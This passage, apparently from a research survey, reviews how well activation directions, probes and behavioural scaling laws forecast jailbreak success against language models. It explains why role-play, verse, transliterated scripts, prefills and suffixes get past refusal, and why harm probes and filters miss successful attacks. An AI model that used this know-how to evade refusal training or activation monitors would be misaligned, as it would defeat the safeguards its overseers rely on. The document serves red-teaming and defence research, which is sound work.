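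Refusal connectivity, by contrast, made a significant difference on its own only on Vicuna. Once the statistical model also included push, requests that started further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four language models. A plausible reason is that such requests also tend to get pushed further, which hides their greater resistance unless push is accounted for separately.

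Together, these measurements and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, where the fewest suffixes transferred. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most 5% on any model.

The study also tested whether changing the measured quantities changes the outcome. Rewording a request to alter its projection had a real but tiny effect, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Changing the automated search to favour larger pushes raised the transfer rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting but lowered it at others. Push therefore seems to be part of what causes transfer, at least for suffixes.

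These results don't forecast how well a new format will work. The study fitted its statistical model to the same pairs it explains, and all of those pairs, nearly a million for each language model, use one format. Role-play or a cipher could produce the same push and have a quite different success rate.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A single measurement could also fail because the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that subtracting averages at the last token of the user's request gives a harmfulness direction, which reflects whether the model recognises the request as harmful. Subtracting them at the tokens that follow the request and introduce the answer gives the refusal direction.

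*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed the refusal and harm directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. On the Llama model, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. In those late layers, a prompt can have a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, or the reverse.

They then measured both signals at layer 27 for successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

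| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | strong | suppressed |
| Rewriting of the request by another model | suppressed | strong |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed |

A tester who forecast from the refusal direction alone would have expected the rewriting attack's successful prompts to fail, because they had a refusal signal. Using only the harm signal would lead to the same mistake with the persona attack. Measuring both signals would flag all three attacks, since at least one signal was low in each.

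It's not yet clear how well the two signals predict which attacks will work, because Chua and colleagues plotted only successful ones. If the refusal signal is also suppressed in persona prompts that fail, the measurement only detects that a prompt uses a persona, not whether it will work.

The harm signal returned once the model began to answer. During the answer, both signals were about as strong for the persona and rewriting attacks as for ordinary harmful text, and moderate for the code attack. A monitor that can stop an answer partway could use these signals, but they appear too late to forecast whether an attack will work.

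Chua and colleagues also trained the models so that the two signals rise together on harmful requests. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both models. This suggests that the gap between the signals contributes to jailbreaks. However, the training also included examples of refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Role-play

Role-play jailbreaks state the harmful request openly, so they are useful for finding where refusal breaks down. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put requests from two safety benchmarks into four role-play formats and tested them on four open models. Refusal rates fell from 41–99% for the plain requests to 0–10% for the role-play versions.

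They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and grammatical form. The average activation for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones gives a contrast, $\mathbf{r}$, for plain prompts. Doing the same inside the role-play gives a second contrast, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. They scored how much of the original contrast survives as

$$\rho=\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^{2}}.$$

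A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none is left. If the plain contrast is (4, 3), as in the earlier example, and role-play reduces it to (1, 1), the score is 7/25, or 0.28.

Role-play led three models to answer some requests from one benchmark that they had otherwise refused. For these requests, the score in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request, but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while processing them, but little of that distinction was left when the answer began. For requests that the models still refused in role-play, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

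The difference between 0.14 and 0.26 may be less useful for forecasting than it looks, because these are averages over groups that Chowdhury and colleagues formed after seeing which requests the model refused. A tester can't form those groups before trying a new format, and the averages don't show how much the values for individual prompts overlap between groups. The comparison was also flawed because the plain prompts included a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked. This flaw probably doesn't explain the result, because Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

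The activations just before the answer influence refusal. With the prompt unchanged, adding back the missing contrast raised refusal to 100% at the best settings, and removing the contrast from plain requests produced non-refusals up to 97% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues tested these edits on the same requests they had used to build them, so the figures are likely optimistic. They used held-out requests to test later edits, each of which removed the effect of one part of the role-play. Those edits also usually reduced harmful compliance, but they could make a model refuse harmless requests, and one raised such refusals by 34 percentage points on Llama and 87 on Gemma.

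The study's most useful result for forecasting may be that the parts of a role-play can strengthen each other's effects. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each format into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions, and tested every combination. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Each part raised compliance less when used alone. Testing these parts separately and adding up their effects would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

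### Verse

The effect of poetry is also hard to attribute to individual poetic devices. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, using one model, Qwen3-14B, which was far more likely to comply with requests in verse than in prose. They removed devices such as rhyme, metre and metaphor from poems that had worked, and added the same devices to prose that had failed, using 30 pairs for each test.

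No single device was necessary or sufficient. Changing one device switched the outcome about 16% of the time in either direction. For example, removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. Those seven harmful answers apparently resulted from replacing openly harmful words with milder ones to make the text rhyme, rather than from the rhyme itself. Restoring the harmful words to the poems, and removing them from the prose, was the only wording change that consistently affected safety.

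This fits Xue and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to refuse partly in response to particular linguistic cues. But models often refuse even when those cues are missing. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared plain harmful requests with and without obvious trigger words. A small Qwen model refused all of them, and SmolLM2, a model with weaker safety training, refused 66% of those with trigger words and 59% of those without. Verse seems to need both milder vocabulary and an unusual style to avoid refusal, and Sorokoletova and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

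Sorokoletova and colleagues also looked for signs of success in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They could identify verse from attention patterns with 98.5% accuracy, but could separate harmful from safe answers to poems with only about 66% accuracy, when always guessing "safe" would have been right 53% of the time. The model processes verse differently, but that difference only weakly predicts which poems will work. The patterns also came from the first 50 tokens of each answer, so these predictions weren't made before the model started answering. The researchers did not measure the refusal direction, which verse could still affect in ways that don't show up in attention.

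### Rewritten scripts

When a prompt uses an unusual script, a tester has to distinguish a failure to refuse from a failure to understand. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote 200 harmful requests in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters), Hindi in Latin letters, and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters), then gave both the original and rewritten versions to ten open models.

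| Script | Refused | Off topic |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 92.5% | 1.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% |

In most cases where a model stopped refusing, it answered about something else. For each combination of model and rewritten script, at most 4.5% of responses contained specific harmful content. A tester who saw the refusal signal fall on these prompts and predicted a successful jailbreak would have been right under keyword matching but usually wrong under a stricter judge.

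The models could often work out the meaning when asked to. Given four possible meanings for each Arabizi request, Qwen3-4B chose the right one 78.5% of the time. But when it had to answer the same kind of requests, it refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% in Arabic. When Bin Safi had models convert each request to the normal script before answering their own version, refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. In the best case, a Gemma model's refusal rate for Hindi requests in Latin letters rose from 34% to 86%.

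Bin Safi then tested whether refusals of requests in a rewritten script depend on the ordinary refusal direction. The experiment removed that direction, computed from prompts in the normal script, while a model answered rewritten requests it had previously refused. Across three Gemma models, this turned 45% to 100% of refusals on Arabizi into compliance, while removing a random direction had no effect.

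With Leetspeak, by contrast, removing the English refusal direction from Llama 3.2 3B flipped only 0% to 2% of refusals, compared with 22% to 30% in plain English. The model understood Leetspeak well and refused most of the requests, but apparently through some other mechanism. Applying a direction to a different kind of input than it came from doesn't seem to explain the low rate, because removing the Arabic refusal direction changed 51% of the same model's English refusals, by a looser measure based on refusal phrases. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar contrast, with 100% of Arabizi refusals flipped but only 29% of Leetspeak ones.

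Each of these percentages is based on only 17 to 46 refusals, and on the Llama model the direction had only a modest effect even in plain English. Still, any forecast of this kind assumes that a direction computed from ordinary prompts also controls refusal in a new format, and for Leetspeak on these two models it mostly doesn't. Bin Safi suggests that the direction may also have less control in larger models, which read such scripts more fluently. If so, the ordinary refusal direction would become a worse guide to unusual scripts as models improve.

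### Attacks on the answer, and a map of formats

In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged but supplies the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Kwon tested this on four small models, which refused 63% to 100% of plain harmful requests but only 0% to 5% under the attack.

A prefill adds text after the prompt, and a prompt's activations can't depend on later text, so they are identical with and without the attack. Any forecast based on the prompt alone must therefore be the same whether the model almost always refuses the request or, with the prefill, almost always answers it. A prefill is not strictly a format, because it leaves the request unchanged, but a format that gets the model to begin its reply compliantly may work partly in the same way.

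Most of the effect seems to be ordinary text continuation, as Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. Kwon tested a version of the Qwen model that had received no safety training, so it had no trained refusal for the attack to defeat. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the supplied words.

Kwon also used a classifier of harmful prompts to map how several attack formats affect the harm signal. Role-play and changes of tense left the signal in place. Encodings that the models could not decode, including Morse code and reversed text, made it collapse. The role-play result agrees with what Chua and colleagues found for personas and what Chowdhury and colleagues found for role-play.

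The map is exploratory, and Kwon reports it only briefly. It shows where the model registers harm, not where attacks succeed. An attack can fail even where the model registers no harm, because a model that can't decode a request can't answer it usefully. A test at three model sizes refuted Kwon's prediction that the blind spot for encodings would shrink steadily as models grew, though the prediction seems reasonable if larger models decode more. The results for individual techniques were also not comparable from one model to another. Neither a model's size nor a map made on a different model is a safe substitute for measuring the model itself.

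### What one direction can forecast

The most direct test of whether a single direction predicts refusal used a weaker version of Kwon's prefill attack, which a small Qwen model resisted on 41 of 70 harmful prompts. The attack was the same every time, so a predictor could not score well just by detecting the attack. A direction built from the difference between refused and answered prompts had an AUROC of 0.65. The best single direction across all layers and the first four positions in the answer reached 0.73, but this is somewhat inflated because Kwon chose it after seeing the results. A classifier using the whole activation reached about 0.85.

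In four sizes of Qwen model, the activations contain more information about the coming refusal than any one direction captures, but in SmolLM2 one direction did as well as the full classifier. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 70 prompts. Forecasting for a new format should be harder than forecasting within a familiar attack.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that no single explanation covers all jailbreaks, partly because the same format can work for one category of harm and fail for another. Their method searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse a given successful jailbreak. On a Llama model it needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. The method only explains jailbreaks that have already worked, so it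 can't predict whether a new one will work.

The projection is most useful to testers for ranking similar prompts on a single model. If a new suffix lowers the projection far more than earlier suffixes did, that suffix is worth testing first. The same applies, with less confidence, to a new role-play that the model clearly understands.

A format with a high projection is still worth testing, because the rewriting attack succeeded even though the refusal signal remained, and prefilling doesn't change the prompt's projection. A low projection on a cipher or an unfamiliar script may mean only that the model failed to decode the request, so the tester should first check whether the model can decode harmless text in the same format.

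The projection alone also can't give an attack success rate. In the suffix study, the effect of a given push differed several-fold between models, so the tester has to learn how the projection relates to the success rate from past outcomes on the same model. Ball and colleagues' comparison of about a dozen effective formats suggests that even this would not be enough, because the formats that reduced the harm signal most were not the ones that worked most often. A better forecast would have to combine the harm signal, the refusal signal and anything else in the activations that is relevant to the answer, with weights learned from both failed and successful jailbreaks.

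## Classifiers trained on the model's activations

A probe scores an activation by giving a weight to each entry. The refusal direction comes from subtracting one average from another, whereas training adjusts a probe's weights until its scores fit the labels on a set of examples. The choice of labels therefore determines what the probe can forecast. Many researchers have trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a forecaster needs to know which attacks will succeed.

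### Harm labels and success labels

For an activation $\mathbf{a}$, the simplest probe's score is

$$s(\mathbf{a})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b)}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation, and $b$ shifts all the scores up or down. To train the probe, researchers run the language model on a set of prompts, record an activation for each (usually at the last token) and give each prompt a label $y_i$ of 1 or 0. An algorithm then finds the weights that minimise

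$$-\sum_i\left[y_i\log s(\mathbf{a}_i)+(1-y_i)\log\bigl(1-s(\mathbf{a}_i)\bigr)\right].$$

A prompt with label 1 adds about 0.1 to this total if the classifier scores it 0.9, but 2.3 if the classifier scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. Training the classifier doesn't change the language model.

Harm labels describe the request and usually come with the dataset. Success labels take more work to produce because they record how a particular judge rated a particular model's answer. Researchers have to generate and judge an answer to every training prompt, then start again for each new model.

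Harm labels assign a 1 to every jailbreak, whether or not it worked. Training on them doesn't push the probe to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so any ranking between the two is a by-product. Success labels assign a 0 to the failures, so the probe has to learn features that distinguish them from the successes.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing, such as a web page. They measured how the last token's attention was divided between the developer's instructions and that text. They then trained two classifiers on these measurements, one to predict whether an attack was present and the other to predict whether the model would follow it. The two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular, so the classifiers relied on largely different information.

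The presence classifier worked perfectly on all six types of attack even after training on only one. But when Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts under the simplest instructions, 322 of 500 attacks failed, and a filter based on presence alone blocked all 322. Blocking only the attacks that the other classifier predicted would succeed reduced the share of failed attacks blocked to 12.4%. The successful attacks that this filter missed made up 1.6% of all attacks.

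### A harm score that ranks successes below failures

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a good harm score also predicts which jailbreaks succeed. Their main score uses attention rather than activations. They inserted three learned vectors at a fixed place before the user's message and measured the attention from the prompt's last token to these vectors. The fixed place matters because a format changes the prompt's length and content, which would shift the location of any measurement taken at the prompt's own tokens. A classifier built from decision trees turned the measurements into a harm score. After training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from a public safety dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.985 on other prompts from that dataset.

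Luo's team then tested Llama 3.1 8B, without the inserted vectors, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each request was given once in plain form and once in one of five formats. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 5 of the harmful requests in plain form and with 27 when they were in one of the formats.

The formats reduced the score's AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But among the 100 formatted harmful requests, its AUROC for predicting which ones succeeded was only 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). Pairing each of the 27 successes with each of the 73 failures gives 1,971 pairs, and the score ranked the success higher in only about 434 of them.

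One plausible reason is that a model with refusal training mostly refuses requests it clearly represents as harmful, so the jailbreaks that work tend to have a weaker harm signal. The reversal doesn't depend on formats, since it also appeared among the plain requests (AUROC 0.128), although only five of those succeeded. Differences between formats don't fully explain it either, because successes had lower average scores than failures within each of the five formats, and adjusting for each format's average score raised the AUROC only to 0.333. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that formats weaken the harm signal and separately change whatever governs compliance.

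The reversal also affects filters. The researchers set a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, and in practice it blocked 5.7%. On the formatted harmful requests, the results were:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 31 | 35 |
| Let through | 23 | 42 | 65 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Without the filter, 27 of the 100 requests led to harmful answers. The filter blocked 4 of these 27 successes (14.8%) and 31 of the 73 failures (42.5%). Of the 65 requests it let through, 23 succeeded (35.4%). A stricter filter, which blocked 11.1% of harmless prompts, stopped 8 successes and 59 failures, and 19 of the remaining 33 requests succeeded (58%).

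Even so, the filter stopped four of the 27 successes, while blocking 5.7% of prompts at random would stop only one or two. The reversed ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the successes that got through at the 5% setting. The filter would have missed more than half of them even without a format.

The overall block rate of 35% is misleading, however, because it includes failed attacks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes measuring a probe's detection rate only on attempts that a judge labelled harmful. By that measure, this filter's detection rate is 15%, since it flagged 4 of the 27 attempts that worked.

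### How general the reversal is

A tester who knew about the reversal could treat a low harm score as a sign of likely success, which would raise the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.780. This would work for a new format only if the reversal also occurred there.

This result doesn't depend on the inserted vectors. Luo and colleagues tried four other internal measurements, two of them adapted from published detectors, and found AUROCs of 0.751 to 0.828 for harm and 0.145 to 0.248 for success. Llama Guard, given only the prompt, scored 0.840 for harm and 0.507 for success, close to the 0.5 that a perfect harm detector would get.

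The reversal was much weaker on one of the three models, even though each had a harm score computed from its own attention:

| Model | Successes, plain | Successes, formatted | AUROC for success, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 0.220 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.470 |

Mistral complied with most of the harmful requests in plain form, so its harm signal probably had less influence on its answers.

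The type of attack matters too. Luo's team tried seven stronger attacks on Llama, most of which search automatically for a prompt that works. The pooled AUROC was 0.313, but the AUROC was close to 0.5 for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance and for one in which another model keeps refining the request. For those two attacks, a reversed score would be little better than guessing.

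The ranking may also differ in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a harm classifier on such models. The classifier's median score was 0.9984 for prompts that led to harmful compliance, so successful prompts did not typically score low. Harmful prompts that the models refused also scored highly.

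Encoded text raises a separate problem, because the harm score may detect only that the text is encoded. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the harm score separated them from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but a simple character statistic that uses no language model reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the harm score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 for three encodings, and four other models averaged about the same.

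*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe for the content of encoded prompts. The probe worked on fourteen encodings according to one statistical test, but a comparison with text that models cannot decode reduced that number to two.

The main result rests on only 27 successes, 21 of them from two of the five formats. The other three formats had two each. The results for other models and attacks add less evidence than they seem to, because they reuse the same pool of 200 base requests. Luo's team estimates that its 23 results across models, attacks and judges carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. Random variation in the sampled answers is a smaller concern, because five further answers to each prompt gave AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how the researchers combined them.

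The choice of judge changed the success rate a lot but did not remove the reversal. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted an answer as a success only if it gave substantive, actionable help. It found 14 successes on Llama, all among Llama Guard's 27, and the AUROC was still 0.220. On Mistral's answers, the two judges agreed only 66% of the time. For the attack that keeps refining the request, the success rate was 52% according to Llama Guard and 7% according to Qwen3. The researchers left a third judge out of their conclusions because it counted about 30% of outright refusals as successes. They did not have people check the labels blind.

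### Probes trained on success

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict directly whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. They tested five open models on 300 harmful requests, each presented plainly and with 35 attack methods, for 10,800 attempts per model. An automated judge labelled the answers. Successes were rare on most models (8% on Llama 3.1 8B), so the researchers trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. They trained a linear probe and two kinds of small neural network on activations at the prompt's last token.

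The probes were tested on new prompts from methods in the training data, then in held-out format tests on the ten most successful methods. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three kinds of probe. In the last column, each probe's accuracy is averaged over the held-out methods.

| Model | Known methods | Held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
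| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The probes did well on jailbreak methods in their training data and poorly on others, except on Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. These features seem to affect the outcome, since adjusting activations with a neural-network probe raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, or lowered it to about 5%.

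The held-out accuracies are hard to interpret, though. Each held-out method was tested on 300 prompts, one per request, so successes were much rarer in the test than in training. On Llama 3.2, the best method worked only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate on every method. The probes were only 55% to 64% accurate, so they must have predicted far too many successes. They may still have ranked the prompts reasonably well, but accuracy doesn't measure ranking.

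Luo and colleagues got much better results when they retrained a classifier on the same attention measurements, but with labels for whether each attack had worked on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept all versions of a base request on the same side of the train-test split. The AUROC was 0.930 within the five known formats and 0.875 when they held out each format in turn.

Part of this score reflects differences between formats, because about 85% of the success-failure pairs come from two different formats. But a baseline that knew each format's actual success rate reached only about 0.77, so the classifier had also learned something about individual requests. That conclusion depends on Llama Guard's labels. Under Qwen3's labels the AUROC fell to 0.883, and with only 14 successes the researchers could no longer separate the effect of the format from that of the individual request.

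The activation classifier had an AUROC of 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a separate dataset with more varied and natural jailbreaks. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.651, so the advantage of using activations was modest, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.139. The researchers trained the classifier on some WildJailbreak prompts and tested it on others, so the 0.725 does not measure transfer from the five formats. Success was harder to predict on WildJailbreak than on those formats, even with training examples from the same dataset.

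### Does closeness explain the difference?

Both studies use Llama 3.1 8B, but their results on held-out formats differ greatly. An obvious explanation is that the formats in Luo and colleagues' study are more alike. All five put a readable English frame around an unchanged request: a role-play, a claim of authority, a simulated assistant without filters, a compliant opening or a research pretext. The 35 methods in Kirch and colleagues' study also include encodings, altered spelling, little-used languages, long lists of examples and suffixes found by automated search.

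Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence in *Beyond AUROC* that closeness matters, although they studied whether attacks are detected, not whether they succeed. One of their detectors compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of the prompts from one suffix attack. It caught all of them after the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts resembling that attack. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts made no difference.

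Adding similar examples can also reduce detection. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of eleven other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5%.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also found that its probes detected harm better in conversations from real deployments and outside vendors when the training data included other conversations from those sources. In one comparison within a single synthetic dataset, moving from simulated environments to ones that run real code barely reduced the probes' performance.

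But closeness doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies of jailbreak success. The ten most successful methods on Llama 3.1 in Kirch and colleagues' data were also mostly readable English. They included three personas and two pairs of closely related templates, so many of the held-out methods probably resembled one used in training. In Fomin's detection results, leaving out a similar dataset mattered a lot for plain harmful requests but hardly at all for jailbreaks.

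The studies also differ in what they measured, since one reported accuracy on activations and the other AUROC on attention. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.875 could still have poor accuracy if its threshold were badly placed. Similarity between the training formats and the one being forecast probably explains part of the difference in results, but it is unclear how much. A better test would use one model, one set of measurements and AUROC throughout, and remove formats from training in order of their similarity to the one being forecast.

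### Near-perfect harm probes on new data

Harm probes lose accuracy on new datasets even when predicting harm, the task they were trained for. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from seven models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on other prompts from the same datasets, but the paper reports that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. In the detailed results, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on harmful requests and by 4 to 21 points on harmless ones.

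One probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on new data. This is far worse than guessing, so the probe must have learned a cue that predicted the wrong label there. Its harmful training examples may have been mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly instructions. If so, the probe would have classified harmful instructions as harmless.

Further experiments support this kind of explanation. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so a probe could do well there without representing harm. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. A Llama probe that was 99.5% accurate on the originals correctly labelled only 20.6% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their structure, the probe's accuracy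 rose to 96.0%. Probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

Three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset when the researchers asked them to classify requests as safe or unsafe, so the probes had failed to use information that the models had.

Training on more varied data seems to help a lot. Fomin's AUROC on held-out datasets was still 0.912 after training on many sources. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used 29 datasets and found that the AUROC of the best of five probe designs dropped from 0.998 to 0.918. AUROC makes the problem look smaller than accuracy does because it doesn't penalize badly placed thresholds. With a fixed threshold, all five designs were under 3% accurate on one held-out dataset.

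Alotaibi and Ahmed found that what a probe detects can depend on the layer. Their early-layer probe separated two harmless datasets (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it mostly detected topic. Their middle-layer probe detected harm and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of 300 jailbreaks from a search designed to get past it.

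A probe can also have a good AUROC on an attack and still catch almost none of it when used as a filter. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 2 that reached an AUROC of 0.882 on the suffix attack, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless user prompts, it caught only 0.2% of the attack prompts. Nearly all the attack prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few percent of them. A tester might still find that ranking useful for deciding what to examine first.

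### Signals missed at the last token

Most of these probes use only the last token of the prompt, by which point a jailbreak format may already have weakened the harm signal. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates. The last row shows how often the probes flagged harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

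| Share flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Enlarging the probe did not reliably improve detection. When Doda widened the probe's middle layer from 64 to 1,024, detection of jailbreaks rose by about six points on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral and fell by about eight points on OLMo.

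The signal was often present earlier in the prompt. The probes missed 696 jailbreaks across the three models, and Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of them. In all 279, the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens and a low score at the end of the prompt.

Flagging a prompt whenever any token scores highly would catch all the jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in the test. Doda got better results by modelling how activations change from token to token. Doda trained one statistical model on the activation sequences in plain harmful requests and another on those in harmless prompts, and the detector checked which model fitted a new prompt better. It caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts.

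A drop in the classifier's score between the request and the start of the answer may predict a jailbreak's success better than a high score alone. In Chowdhury and colleagues' successful role-plays, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was clear at the request's tokens and mostly gone just before the answer. Doda's study doesn't test this prediction, because it measured detection rather than success. A detector that finds the harmful request wherever it appears makes a better filter, but a tester can't use it to tell a successful jailbreak from a failed one.

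### Which failures better probes could repair

Training a classifier on success labels addresses the mismatch that Luo and colleagues found. If their success-trained classifier blocked 35 of the 100 formatted requests, as the harm filter did, about 4 of the remaining 65 would succeed, compared with 23 for the harm filter. That result covers known formats, so the improvement could be smaller on a new one.

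Better training data can remove some misleading cues. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on attacks and otherwise matching conversations without an attack. The median AUROC across six models was 0.87, compared with 0.99 for the same probes in the usual test. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data raised the median to 0.98 in applications already represented in that data. The equivalent for success probes would be to train on examples that share a request and have similar formats but different outcomes, so that recognising the format isn't enough to score well.

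A probe that reads more than the last token could recover signals that fade during the prompt, and a neural network can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for a deployed product, found that the best design varied with the kind of data.

A better probe can't recover information that the model never computed. If a model hasn't decoded a cipher, its activations can't reveal whether the hidden request is harmful. A better probe also can't remove the uncertainty from random sampling and disagreement between judges.

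New formats are harder to forecast, because the activations may contain useful information that can't be identified in advance. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studied probes that detect deception and found small sets of features, 8 to 15 on average, that carried over well from the training data to a new dataset. But the search used labelled examples from the new dataset, which a forecaster wouldn't have.

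A probe can also rank attacks well and still misestimate their success rate. If it was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, it will tend to predict too many successes where they are rare. Testers can correct this using formats with known success rates, but the correction may not work for a new format. When Luo and colleagues recalibrated their harm score on its original data, the scores became more accurate as probabilities on that data but less accurate on prompts that had been machine-translated out of English and back.

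Qin and colleagues come closest to the required forecast. They estimated how vulnerable a model is under a given set of instructions by averaging the classifier's predicted chance of success over many attacks. Higher estimates went with higher measured success rates. However, these attacks were of the same kinds that the classifier was trained on, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a new format.

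## Forecasts from the model's behaviour

A tester who can't read a model's activations can still extrapolate from its judged responses. Researchers have done this to predict results for more attempts at the same requests, for many more queries of the same kind, and for new models. To forecast a new format, a tester needs a method that generalizes beyond the formats already tested.

### More attempts at the same requests

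*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack in which the attacker keeps sending a harmful request with small random changes until a response is harmful or the attempts run out. The study tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once without changes worked for 0.6% of the requests, while trying up to 10,000 random variations worked for 78%.

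The success rate rose with the number of attempts, $N$, roughly as

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ sets the success rate at the first attempt, and $b$ sets how quickly it improves. Taking logarithms again gives $\log(-\log \mathrm{ASR})=\log a-b\log N$, which is a straight line when plotted against $\log N$. A tester measures the success rate for small values of $N$, fits the line, and extends it to larger ones. With the invented values $a=4$ and $b=0.3$, the forecast is:

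| Attempts per request | $aN^{-b}$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 78% |

Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for image requests and 2.5 points for audio requests. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates. The slope $b$ was similar for many models, but $a$ varied a lot, so a tester still has to measure each model.

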